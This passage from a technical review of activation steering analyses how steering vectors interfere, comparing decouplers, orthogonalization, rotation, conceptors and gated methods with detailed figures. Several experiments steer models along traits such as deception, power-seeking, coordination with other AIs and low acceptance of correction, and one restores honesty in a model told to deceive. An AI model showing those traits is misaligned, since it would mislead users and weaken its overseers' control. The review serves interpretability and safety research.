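| Whitened cosine | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
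| Probe without the matrix W | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Matrix and probe | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.35 / 0.37 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.89 |

The full method predicts interference better than the plain cosine in every comparison, but it is still far below the limit. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably. With all 67 behaviors, the correlations for new vectors fall to between 0.22 and 0.30. The method fits W and the probes without steered text, but Ong and colleagues chose how strongly to smooth the fit of W by checking forecasts against cross-effects they had already measured. With a fixed smoothing setting, the correlations for new vectors on the two Gemma models were 0.27 and 0.33.

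The method is more useful for predicting signs. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. When an effect in this group really was among the largest, the predicted sign was right at least 90% of the time. However, the group contained only about a fifth of the effects that really were largest.

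The plain cosine did almost as well on this test. It got 66%, 75% and 67% of signs right, and the differences were within the margin of error. Its overall failure therefore comes mostly from pairs with small or moderate cosines. A large cosine is a reasonable hint about the direction of a cross-effect, but a cosine near zero is weak evidence that there is no effect. The cosine also requires a steering vector for the affected behavior, whereas the newer method needs only a probe, so it can predict changes in behaviors that nobody has managed to steer.

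Neither method predicts the size of individual effects well. Ranking behaviors by their average change across steering vectors works better. On Gemma-3-4B, 54% of the behaviors in this ranking's top five were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25% for the forecast. But the ranking requires measurements of how other vectors affect each behavior, which an engineer starting from scratch would not have.

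The matrix W does give a rough idea of a vector's total side effects. Among steering vectors scaled to length 1, those that are longer after multiplication by W tend to change other behaviors more. The rank correlation was 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models. Part of this correlation may be due to Ong and colleagues using different steering strengths for different vectors. After they adjusted for strength, the relationship was still clear in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B but uncertain in Gemma-3-4B.

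Most of the forecast's errors come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the predicted change in activations with the real change caused by steering, the correlations for new vectors hardly improved on average. When they also refitted the probes to measured cross-effects, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A linear readout can therefore predict side effects fairly well, but the features that reveal a behavior in ordinary text differ slightly from those that change its score under steering.

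Better probes would still not predict interactions, because the forecast is linear. Its prediction for two vectors added at the same layer is always the sum of its predictions for each. The operator has to run the combination to check whether that sum is right.

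## Can interference be removed by redesigning the vectors or their strengths?

Interference can be only partly removed. An operator can cancel measured cross-effects by choosing all the strengths together, if the required strengths are usable and the gains stay the same. Redesigning the vectors by their geometry takes less work because it doesn't require behavior scores. It can make parts of an activation independent of one another, but steering one behavior still changes the scores for others, though often less than before. In the sycophancy and warmth example, the best published method preserved about two-fifths of the warmth that plain addition lost.

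### Working backwards from the gain matrix

A gain matrix predicts outputs from inputs, y = Gu. A decoupler reverses the calculation. The engineer decides on the output changes r and sets the inputs to

u = G⁻¹r

so that y = GG⁻¹r = r. For the invented honesty and refusal gains used earlier, G = [15, −10; −6, 20] and G⁻¹ is about [0.083, 0.042; 0.025, 0.063]. Raising honesty by 12 points with refusal unchanged takes 1 unit of honesty strength and 0.3 units of refusal strength. The operator who retuned by hand arrived at the same settings.

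If both vectors are added at the same layer, choosing their strengths together is the same operation as redesigning the vectors, because each column of G⁻¹ gives the weights for combining them into a new vector. One such vector, 0.083 times the honesty vector plus 0.025 times the refusal vector, raises honesty by one point and leaves refusal unchanged.

If only one of the side effects matters, engineers can also cancel the coupling in just that direction. Suppose they add 0.3 units of refusal strength for every unit of honesty strength but make no reverse correction. Refusal then stays steady when the honesty setting changes, but changing the refusal setting still lowers honesty.

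A fixed decoupler can leave some interference even on a well-behaved plant. In an example from *Interaction*, it removes all the steady coupling, but a command to the second output still disturbs the first while the plant settles. The nearest equivalent in steering is variation between prompts. G contains average gains, so a decoupler built from it cancels the average side effect, but most individual prompts still have some side effect.

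### When the inverse fails

When two inputs do almost the same thing, a decoupler magnifies small errors in them, as described earlier. Skogestad and Morari (1987), in *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance*, worked out by how much. Let the real change in input i be (1 + Δᵢ) times the requested one. A request to raise the first of two outputs by one unit then raises it by

1 + λ₁₁Δ₁ + λ₁₂Δ₂

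A distillation column in *Multivariable Feedback Control* has λ₁₁ = 35.1 and λ₁₂ = −34.1. Suppose the two inputs should raise the first output by 1 unit and leave the second unchanged. If the first input moves 5% too far and the second 5% too little, the first output rises by about 4.5 units and the second by about 4.3.

Skogestad and Morari doubt that a real plant can keep such errors below 5%, because they apply to the change in a flow and not to its total. If an engineer raises a flow from 100 to 110 and it actually reaches 111, the total is off by about 1% but the change is off by 10%. Steering has no such errors in its inputs, because software applies each strength exactly. But if a vector works 10% better than average on some kind of prompt, it changes the scores just as a 10% input error would.

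They conclude that engineers should never use a decoupler on a plant with large relative gains. Gjosaeter and Foss (1997), in *On the Use of Diagonal Control Versus Decoupling for Ill-Conditioned Processes*, call a similar rule misleading and argue that decoupling can still work on ill-conditioned plants, based partly on a model of a distillation column. But a plant has feedback to correct some of the error and most steering does not, so the strict rule seems the better default for steering.

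Inputs can also saturate, meaning that they reach a limit before the decoupler's target. Bernhardsson and Åström note that an ordinary decoupler copes badly with this, since the controller for one output has no information about the other input. They recommend inverted decoupling, which computes each correction from the other input's actual value:

u₁ = v₁ − (g₁₂/g₁₁)u₂

Here v₁ is the controller's own command. The first output equals g₁₁v₁ whatever the value of the second input, so it stays on target even if the second input is stuck at its limit. All the error appears in the second output.

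Finally, the gains in a plant drift as equipment ages or conditions change. In a steered model, the gains change with the steering strengths if the vectors interact, so a decoupler can be wrong at the strengths it computes.

### A decoupler for sycophancy and warmth

All these problems appear in the gain matrix calculated earlier from Ogasawara and colleagues' scores, G = [−39, −0.5; −35, 4.5]. The first input is the strength against sycophancy and the second is the strength toward warmth. To get the full 39-point cut in sycophancy with warmth unchanged, the operator would need strengths of about 0.91 and 7.1, calculated from u = G⁻¹r.

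The second strength is far above 1, the end of the usable range, so the operator has to give something up. The gain matrix predicts the cost of each choice:

| Choice | Strength against sycophancy | Strength toward warmth | Change in sycophancy | Change in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupler | 0.91 | 7.1 | −39 | 0 |
| Cap the warmth strength at 1 | 0.91 | 1 | −36 | −27 |
| Cap it and use inverted decoupling | 0.99 | 1 | −39 | −30 |
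| Shrink both strengths until they fit | 0.13 | 1 | −5.5 | 0 |

None of these is a good therapy assistant. The first row might not even work if the strength were available. The four runs contain a 6-point interaction on sycophancy, and at strengths of 0.91 and 7.1 it would add back 6 × 0.91 × 7.1, or about 39 points. That would cancel the entire cut. (The interaction may be noise, and nobody knows whether it would hold so far out.)

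The calculation is also sensitive to measurement error and to the starting point. If the warmth vector's 4.5-point gain were one standard error higher, the required warmth strength would fall to about 3.6, and if it were one standard error lower, the strength would be in the hundreds. If the operator instead computes the gains with both vectors on as the starting point, which gives G = [−33, 5.5; −36, 3.5], the same request leads to strengths of −1.7 and −17, so the decoupler would try to reduce sycophancy by steering toward it and against warmth.

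### Decoupling directions instead of scores

Measuring G takes thousands of answers, so most researchers use an easier measurement, the activation's dot product with each steering vector (here called a reading). They try to make the readings change independently of each other.

Put k vectors of length one side by side as the columns of a matrix R. Adding them to an activation with strengths u changes the readings by

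RᵀRu

so RᵀR is itself a gain matrix, with readings as outputs in place of scores. Its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries are the cosines between the vectors. The two standard ways of removing overlap turn out to be the two kinds of decoupler.

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization is the one-way kind. It keeps the first vector, subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first, subtracts from the third whatever lies along either of those, and so on. For two vectors,

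u₂′ = u₂ − (u₁ · u₂)u₁

and engineers usually stretch the result back to length one. Adding u₂′ does not change the first reading, but adding u₁ still changes the second. The result depends on the order. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.87, such as those for coordinating with other AIs and seeking power, whichever comes second loses all but 0.49 of its length before the stretching.

Dual vectors are the full decoupler. They are the columns of

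R(RᵀR)⁻¹

and multiplying this by Rᵀ gives the identity matrix. Adding the first dual vector therefore moves the first reading by one unit and leaves all the others where they were. The order doesn't matter, but the vectors get long. For steering vectors of length one, the squared length of each dual vector equals the corresponding relative gain of RᵀR. A cosine of 0.87 gives a relative gain of 4.1 and a length of 2.0. A cosine of 0.99 gives 50 and 7.1. Long pushes damage text, so full decoupling is least affordable where the overlap is worst.

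Take two vectors with a cosine of 0.8, and suppose the operator wants to raise the first reading by 1 and lower the second by 1. Each method applies its own two vectors with strengths of 1 and −1:

| Method | Change in first reading | Change in second reading | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.63 |
| Gram–Schmidt, first vector kept | 1 | 0.2 | 1.41 |
| Gram–Schmidt, second vector kept | −0.2 | −1 | 1.41 |
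| Dual vectors | 1 | −1 | 3.16 |

With plain addition, the two vectors mostly cancel each other. Gram–Schmidt sets one reading exactly to its intended value but moves the other in the wrong direction. Dual vectors set both readings correctly, but their combined vector is five times as long as the one from plain addition.

However, none of this gives the operator new options. Every row of the table adds some mixture of the same two vectors, and at one layer any fixed mixture amounts to a choice of strengths u for the original vectors. To a first approximation, the reachable scores are therefore still those given by Gu. Making the vectors orthogonal only changes which settings produce those scores. This fits the experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, in which exactly orthogonal vectors still moved other traits about as much as their own target traits.

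The dual construction is more promising if the columns of R are directions that predict behavior scores, such as score gradients or probes. A dual vector would then cancel first-order cross-effects on the scores themselves. It could also lie outside the span of the original steering vectors, which would make it a new control. Its quality depends entirely on the probes. The forecasts from Ong and colleagues' probes were far from accurate, so a dual vector built from them would probably leave much of the coupling in place.

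### New coordinates for the activation

Ogasawara and colleagues call their method orthogonalization, but it does not alter the steering vectors. It rewrites the activation. For two steering vectors, it splits each activation x into

x = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

where r is the part at right angles to both vectors. There is only one way to do this as long as u₁ and u₂ point along different lines. The numbers z₁ and z₂ are the new coordinates. The method changes them, leaves r alone and puts the activation back together.

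To find the coordinates z of an activation x efficiently, Ogasawara and colleagues put the steering vectors in the columns of a matrix U and build an orthonormal basis Q for their span. They then set V = QᵀU and compute z = V⁻¹Qᵀx, which is the same as taking the dot product of x with each dual vector. The method thus uses the dual vectors to measure the activation and changes it along the original ones.

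They allow the engineer to change the coordinates either by adding to them or by setting them to chosen values, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose the engineer adds α to the first coordinate and β to the second. The rebuilt activation is

r + (z₁ + α)u₁ + (z₂ + β)u₂ = x + αu₁ + βu₂

This is the same as plain addition. Changing one coordinate does not change the other, but the model receives the same activation as before, so the change of coordinates alone does not decouple anything.

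If the engineer sets the coordinates to s and t, the result is

r + su₁ + tu₂ = x + (s − z₁)u₁ + (t − z₂)u₂

The push now grows with the activation's initial distance from the target, so an activation already at the target doesn't move. Ablation works similarly for a single vector, since it sets a reading to zero.

Setting is also useful without the new coordinates. Ogasawara and colleagues test this simpler version, in which the engineer sets one reading after the other, but setting the second reading changes the first. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.8 and both readings start at zero, setting the first reading to 1 and then the second to −1 leaves the first at −0.44. Setting coordinates avoids this, and the order makes no difference.

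To make the targets meaningful, they rescale each coordinate so that +1 is the average position of the examples that show the trait and −1 is the average of those that don't. In practice, they replace these averages with the ends of the range over which the vector works well.

### Warmth of 43 instead of 30

In Llama 2 7B, steering against sycophancy and toward warmth by plain addition lowered warmth from the unsteered model's 61.5 to 30.0. Setting coordinates lowered it to 43.0. Sycophancy was 51.5 with both methods. If each score comes from 200 questions and the runs are independent, the 13-point difference in warmth is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real.

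According to the gain matrix, an operator using fixed strengths would need about 0.83 against sycophancy and 2.3 toward warmth to get the same two scores. Setting may do better because it pushes harder toward warmth on tokens that start out cold. Comparing the two methods at the same average push would show whether this explains the whole improvement.

The results table includes another condition, "orthogonal AI", with sycophancy again at 51.5 and warmth at 42.0. "AI" here is short for α-iterative steering, the paper's name for plain addition. The paper doesn't define the orthogonal version, but it can't be addition in the new coordinates, because that is identical to plain addition and would have scored 30.0.

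An appendix mentions removing the sycophancy trait from warmth, which sounds like Gram–Schmidt with the sycophancy vector left unchanged. But that doesn't explain the 42.0 either. The two vectors point in similar directions, so removing the overlap from the warmth vector amounts to steering harder against sycophancy, which should lower warmth according to the gain matrix. Recalibrating the strengths afterwards might account for the difference. As published, the 42.0 remains unexplained, which matters because it nearly matches the full method's score.

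Ogasawara and colleagues acknowledge that much of the coupling remains. After the change of coordinates, the average activations for high sycophancy and for low warmth are still close together, and few of their training examples are warm without being sycophantic. An operator who wants that combination is asking for activations in a region where the researchers have little data.

### Where the simpler methods win

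Their larger experiment steers pairs of traits, such as seeking power and accepting correction, and uses two measures. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score as the second trait's steering strength changes, so lower is better. Range is how far the first trait's score moves between its lowest and highest steering strengths, with the second trait's strength held at one extreme, so higher is better. A method must do well on both, because vectors that did nothing would have perfect sensitivity but no range.

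| Average over strongly overlapping pairs | Plain addition | Setting readings in turn | Setting coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, Llama 2 7B | 1.51 | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set last | 0.83 |
| Range, second trait low | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Range, second trait high | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Range in judged free text, second trait low | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Range in judged free text, second trait high | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |
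| Range, Qwen3-8B, second trait low | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Range, Qwen3-8B, second trait high | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

On the Llama 2 answer-choice scores, most of the benefit comes from setting the traits rather than from the new coordinates. The trait that the engineer sets last has a sensitivity of 0.36, compared with 0.83 for the coordinate method. The average for the traits set first and last is 0.67, which is still lower. When the second trait is low, the range is about the same with or without the new coordinates.

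The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness barely overlap (their cosine is 0.028), so there is hardly anything to orthogonalize. Setting still cuts the sensitivity of wealth-seeking from 0.57 to 0.22, with or without the new coordinates. But it gives short-sightedness a narrower range than plain addition does (1.3 against 2.0 when wealth-seeking is low).

The new coordinates mainly spread control more evenly. When the engineer sets readings in turn, power-seeking has a range of 4.2 alongside low corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), but coordination with other AIs has a range of only 0.2. With coordinates, the ranges are 2.3 and 1.5. Setting coordinates gives the wider range in 11 of the 20 comparisons among overlapping pairs, and setting readings does in the other 9. An operator who needs to control both traits would usually prefer the more even result.

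The other rows are less consistent. In free text rated by a judge model, setting readings in turn barely moved the traits, although it had doubled the range on answer choices. Setting coordinates was only slightly better than plain addition. In Qwen3-8B, plain addition had the widest range when the second trait was high. For coordination alongside strong power-seeking, plain addition moved the score by 1.08, while setting coordinates moved it by 0.02. Ogasawara and colleagues say the method mostly generalizes to Qwen, but in these results it gains in one setting and loses in the other.

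They also steered Llama 3.1 8B toward truthful, less toxic and less biased answers. Plain addition lowered all three scores, with truthfulness falling from 63.0% in the unsteered model to 54.0%. Setting readings raised truthfulness to 84.0%, and setting coordinates raised it to 78.5%. Setting readings, the simpler method, also did slightly better on toxicity and bias.

### One rotation for all the traits

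Ghasemi and colleagues take a different approach in ORBIT, which turns activations instead of adding to them. It works as follows:

1. For each trait, build a plane from two directions. One is the usual difference of means, and the other is the direction in which the paired examples vary most after removing the first.

2. Combine all the planes into one subspace, and use a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular axes for it.

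3. At each token, take the activation's reading on each trait's main direction. A trait with a positive reading needs no correction. A trait with a negative reading gets a weight equal to the size of that reading.

4. Add up the main directions with these weights to get a single target direction.

5. Turn the part of the activation inside the subspace until it points along the target, keeping its length, and leave the rest alone.

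If no trait has a negative reading, the token passes through unchanged. An optional boost then pushes it slightly toward the traits that needed correction. The method acts twice in every layer, whereas engineers usually add vectors at only one or a few layers.

The rotation keeps the push from growing with the number of traits, but it does not make the traits independent. Suppose two traits have directions with a cosine of −0.45 and readings of −3 and −1, and the target is three parts of the first trait to one part of the second. If we ignore the second direction in each plane, the rotation changes the readings to about 3.8 and −0.5, so the second still has the wrong sign. The next intervention may correct it, but would lower the first reading somewhat.

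The table gives average judge scores from 0 to 10 for the traits that each method targeted. Each cell lists the scores for the unsteered model, plain addition and ORBIT.

| Targets | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.80 / 5.75 / 6.11 | 4.10 / 6.88 / 7.03 | 3.86 / 5.80 / 6.14 |
| Two tones | 5.06 / 5.72 / 5.94 | 5.07 / 6.00 / 6.44 | 4.98 / 5.67 / 6.09 |
| Three tones | 5.22 / 5.49 / 5.79 | 5.21 / 5.62 / 5.59 | 5.16 / 5.74 / 5.65 |
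| One trait | 1.43 / 2.69 / 3.99 | 1.29 / 2.89 / 3.48 | 1.40 / 2.20 / 2.91 |
| Two traits | 1.76 / 2.50 / 4.03 | 1.66 / 1.69 / 3.44 | 1.69 / 2.27 / 3.36 |
| Three traits | 1.92 / 2.33 / 3.75 | 1.79 / 1.84 / 3.18 | 1.86 / 2.21 / 3.83 |

ORBIT beats plain addition in every test on the traits (deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy), and in all three models its lead is larger with two or three traits than with one. With three traits in Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT keeps about 70% of its single-trait gain, while plain addition keeps about a third. On tones, plain addition is marginally ahead in two of the three-tone tests, where both methods keep only 13% to 30% of their single-tone gains. These shares are rough because the unsteered scores also change with the number of targets. Changing the geometry won't help much if a judge finds it hard to call an answer both concise and expert.

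ORBIT also beats K-Steering, which follows the gradient of a trained classifier, in all 18 tests. ORBIT's coherence stays between 84 and 90 out of 100, similar to that of plain addition. Ghasemi and colleagues had capped the strength of plain addition to protect coherence.

Some of ORBIT's advantage is unrelated to interference, since it is already ahead when steering a single trait. Ghasemi and colleagues think this is because a rotation can act at every layer without accumulating length. But rotation alone steered weakly on tokens with little of the trait in them, and the best results needed the boost.

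They also report a "geometric gain", the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes in the targeted traits, with a minus sign unless every trait improves. ORBIT's gain is positive in every test, though it is only 0.02 for three tones in Llama-3.2-3B. Plain addition's gain is negative for three tones in all three models. The measure jumps when the change in one trait crosses zero. For example, changes of +2 and +0.01 give a gain of +0.14, while +2 and −0.01 give −0.14. A positive gain means that every targeted trait improved on average, but some may not have improved in individual answers. When Ghasemi and colleagues counted answer by answer for two traits in Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT improved 57% of the targeted traits, compared with 17% for K-Steering.

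### Filtering an activation with conceptors

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, replace the steering vector with a matrix that filters the activation. They collect activations from sentences about a concept, compute their correlation matrix S, and form the conceptor

C = S(S + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where a sets how selective the filter is. In a direction where S has strength σ, the conceptor multiplies the activation by σ/(σ + a⁻²). With a = 1, a direction of strength 9 keeps 90% of its size and one of strength 0.25 keeps 20%. Steering then replaces the activation with the filtered version or blends the two.

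Conceptors can be combined by formula, without retraining. NOT C is I − C, and A AND B is (C_A⁻¹ + C_B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, which keeps only what both conceptors let through. A AND NOT B comes closest to decoupling two concepts. If both conceptors pass a direction at 90%, the combination passes it at about 10%, but if A passes it at 90% and B at 20%, the combination passes it at about 73%.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. The filters for abortion and LGBTQ rights overlap substantially (0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1). For this pair, "abortion and not LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the abortion filter alone, and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22. For political leaning and sentiment, which overlap less (0.19), AND raised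 the probability of the answer that combined both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model did not choose that answer more often. These effects are modest and were measured at the best settings found for each method.

The filters also gave fewer broken outputs than adding the average activation, which is an unusually crude vector. Blending broke down in 13% of the configurations, compared with 58% for adding the average. Replacing the activation outright with its filtered version steered more strongly than blending but broke down in 38%. Adding a contrast with random sentences broke down in 30%.

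Each of these filters is built from both ends of a concept, so a sentiment filter makes answers more emotional without choosing between positive and negative. An operator who wants an assistant to be less sycophantic, rather than more or less focused on the subject of sycophancy, would still need a steering direction.

### Paying less for the same movement

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the target and look for the cheapest way to reach it. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, both scaled to length one, they define collateral damage as

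(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Movement is expensive in directions where activations are usually large. Their method fixes how closely x must align with the steering direction and then minimizes the damage.

In a simplified case without the fixed length, suppose the steering direction is (0.8, 0.6) and a push (x, y) has a penalty of 9x² + y², so movement along the first axis is penalized nine times as heavily as the same movement along the second. Adding the direction itself raises the reading by 1, with a penalty of 6.1. A push of (0.21, 1.39) raises the reading by the same amount with a penalty of only 2.3, although it is longer.

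In Qwen2.5-14B, higher damage went with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks, with correlations below −0.9. But both get worse as steering gets stronger, which would produce a high correlation by itself. The comparison with a simple rotation toward the steering direction is better evidence, since the rotation weights all directions equally. Weighting them unequally made little practical difference. Across four models, average accuracy differed by at most about 0.3 points in either direction, and success at changing the model's refusals by about 2 points.

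Another problem is that this operator needs to protect behavior scores, not accuracy. A behavior might depend on a direction in which activations hardly vary, and moving along that direction would count as doing little damage. Nguyen and colleagues allow other choices of Σ. If an engineer built Σ from the gradients of the scores to protect, the damage would equal, to a first approximation, the sum of the squared cross-effects on those scores. Reducing that sum to zero gives dual vectors again, which still depend on good gradients.

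### Independent activations and coupled scores

Ogasawara and colleagues prove that changing one of their coordinates leaves the other unchanged, but the scores still move in their measurements. Average sensitivity falls from 1.51 to 0.83 rather than to zero, and warmth still drops by 18.5 points. The proof covers only one layer. Later layers use both coordinates to produce every word, and nothing in the method prevents a sycophancy coordinate from affecting warmth there.

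In their survey, Ong and colleagues found widespread coupling even though they added only one vector at a time, which is a stronger reason to distinguish the two kinds of decoupling. Making vectors orthogonal could not have removed those effects, because there was no second vector to overlap with. Geometric methods can stop vectors from cancelling or reinforcing each other when an engineer adds them together, which is a real problem at cosines of 0.87, but they don't directly control how a single vector affects other behaviors.

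Conversely, a decoupler built from measured scores can work even when the activations overlap heavily, because it cancels the effects the engineer measured, regardless of where they arose.

A fair test of any redesign would measure the gain matrix before and after, using the same prompts and scores, and compare cross-effects at strengths that move the target behavior equally far. Otherwise, a method can seem to reduce interference only because it steers less. For sycophancy and warmth, such a test would probably show that the main problem is the weakness of the warmth vector.

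## Do gating, learned combinations and feedback reduce interference?

A decoupler applies the same mixture of vectors to every token, while other methods let the mixture vary. Gating steers only where a behavior is relevant, learned combinations use a trained network to choose the steering, and feedback adjusts the steering during generation. Gating reduces side effects, but probably because the vectors act less often, not because they are less coupled. Learned combinations sometimes work better than adding the vectors, but their advantage over prompting is small or untested. Feedback improves the steering of single behaviors, but a study that applied it to two attributes of music at once got mixed results.

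### Less coupling or fewer collisions

Suppose each steering vector has a gate, a rule that sets how much of the vector to apply, from 0 (none) to 1 (full strength). Write p₁ and p₂ for the values of two gates on a given prompt. Leaving out curvature, the second-order formula from earlier gives the average change in a score as

g₁ avg(p₁) + g₂ avg(p₂) + h₁₂ avg(p₁p₂)

The last term shrinks if the two gates are rarely open together, even though h₁₂ is unchanged. In the invented honesty formula, 60 + 15a − 10b − 10ab, honesty is 55 when both vectors are fully on for every prompt. If the honesty vector acts on half the prompts and the refusal vector on a separate fifth, average honesty is 60 + 7.5 − 2 = 65.5. Honesty is still 55 on any prompt that opens both gates.

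Gating is good enough for many purposes. A refusal vector isn't useful when someone asks for a cake recipe, so switching it off there does no harm. But when a user insists that a dangerous dose is safe and asks for help taking it, the model needs to refuse and resist flattery at the same time. And because honesty matters in nearly every answer, an honesty gate that worked properly might rarely switch its vector off.

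An engineer could tell the two explanations apart by running the two-by-two experiment only on prompts where both gates open. None of the studies below reports such a test.

### Steering only some prompts

Conditional steering uses one gate for the whole prompt. In the version that Siu and colleagues tested, the software steers only if the cosine between the prompt's activations and a "condition vector" exceeds a learned threshold. They compared three settings: the standard one keeps the filter described earlier on shifts in next-token predictions, the unfiltered one drops it, and the conditional one replaces it with the gate.

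Without the filter, steering against refusal or hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. For refusal, gated steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, with about as little entanglement as the standard setting. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only a little entanglement.

The gate did worse on bias. It has to distinguish bias questions from the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it, and the two are so similar that it opened when it shouldn't have. A sycophancy gate could easily have the same problem, since a user who wants agreement often sounds like any other user.

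Siu and colleagues steered one behavior at a time, so vectors could not interfere with each other. The gate presumably helped because it kept the vector off during many tests of other behaviors. Side effects remained when the vector was active. Gated steering against bias sharply reduced accuracy on questions about self-contradictory documents, and in Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing implicit bias could increase explicit bias.

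### Steering only some tokens

Herbster and colleagues steer a model toward honesty only at tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. They get the boundary and the steering direction by training a logistic regression to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers. One of their two methods moves the activation along that direction to a fixed target within the honest range, and the other reflects it across the boundary.

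With the boundary at 0 and the target at 2, the two methods do the following:

| Reading before steering | After moving to the target | After reflecting |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference matters most for tokens just below the boundary. On Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary text unrelated to honesty falls near or below the boundary, so the gate opens on text that needs no correction. This is the same kind of gating error as in the bias experiment. The target method then moves those tokens a long way, which accounts for the loss of general capabilities mentioned earlier. Reflection barely moves them, so the error does little harm.

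Herbster and colleagues also compared both gated methods with adding a fixed vector to every token. All three had similar success. They largely restored honesty in a model instructed by a malicious system prompt to deceive, and compassion in one instructed to be dismissive. But the fixed vector had more side effects than the gated methods. It lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks and led to the most repeated text in long conversations.

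Honesty and compassion were steered in separate runs. Applying both rules at the same layer would cause the ordering problem described in the last section unless the two directions were at right angles.

### Learning the gates and vectors together

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, train a gate and a vector for every behavior in one go. Their method, MAT-Steer, replaces an activation h with

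h′ = h + Σ pᵢ(h)vᵢ, where pᵢ(h) = sigmoid(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

and then rescales the result to the length of h. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so each token gets its own mixture of vectors. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

- The alignment term measures how far the steered activations from bad answers differ from the activations of good ones. It compares whole distributions and not just their averages, and it doesn't need a good and a bad answer to the same question.
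- The preservation term penalizes a gate for opening on activations from good answers.
- The sparsity term penalizes a gate for opening on activations from bad answers, so that it opens no further than the alignment term requires.
- The orthogonality term is the sum of the squared cosines between the vectors.

No loss term directly penalizes two gates for opening on the same token. As written, the preservation and sparsity terms count each gate only on its own behavior's examples. The trained gates were still fairly selective. On 100 toxic texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates 0.14. On 100 neutral texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08 and the others 0.12. If the gates open independently, p₁p₂ averages about 0.09 on the toxic texts, so an interaction between the toxicity vector and another would be less than a tenth of its size with both fully on. This reduction would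 occur even if the vectors themselves were just as coupled as before.

The main test steered Llama-3.1-8B toward truthful, non-toxic and unbiased answers at once. The table gives accuracy on one dataset for each.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.3% | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| LITO, the strongest rival steering method | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
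| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| MAT-Steer and examples in the prompt | 62.7% | 58.3% | 63.5% |

All three scores rose together, which often doesn't happen with plain addition. But the study does not report results for each behavior steered alone, so readers cannot calculate an interaction. The closest thing to a measure of interference is the drop in accuracy on the original three datasets when a fourth, of science questions, was added. The drop averaged 0.3 points with MAT-Steer, 1.1 with LITO and 2.7 with fine-tuning.

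Nguyen and colleagues also removed one term at a time and measured truthfulness. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 57.4% without the preservation term, to 58.1% without sparsity, and to 59.7% without orthogonality. Deciding when to steer therefore seems to matter more than keeping the vectors orthogonal, which fits the weak results for orthogonality elsewhere. However, the test set had only about 400 questions, and a gate that avoids unnecessary steering should help even with a single behavior. Measuring all three scores in the ablation would have given more evidence about interference.

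Another comparison, meant to show that the gates pick the right tokens, seems to mix two models, so I would not rely on it. Steering every token scored 58.1% on truthfulness, against 61.9% for MAT-Steer. But the unsteered scores in that comparison exactly match those of Qwen2.5-7B elsewhere in the paper, while the MAT-Steer scores are those of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Trouble replicating MAT-Steer

Ogasawara and colleagues tried to repeat the main test but could not fully reproduce the data split or adapt the code, so they quoted the published scores next to their own.

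| Scores | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, no steering | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Published, MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Ogasawara and colleagues, no steering | 63.0% | 89.0% | 59.5% |

Ogasawara and colleagues' unsteered model beats the published MAT-Steer scores on truthfulness and toxicity, and nearly matches the one on bias. Their use of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B can't fully explain this, because the MAT-Steer paper also tested a chat version, whose unsteered scores were only 51.2%, 50.0% and 53.1%. Ogasawara and colleagues say they used the same scoring code and found high baselines with several data splits.

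Nobody can compare MAT-Steer's gains with those of other methods until someone runs them on the same questions, because a gain of 10 points from a baseline of 48% is not directly comparable to a gain of 6 points from 89%. This doesn't show that MAT-Steer fails.

### Following the gradient of one classifier

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replace the separate vectors with one small neural network. It takes an activation and gives a logit for each of K behaviors. Their method, K-Steering, moves the activation in the direction that raises the wanted logits fastest:

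h′ = h + α∇(average wanted logit − average unwanted logit)

Because the network is nonlinear, this direction can differ from one activation to the next.

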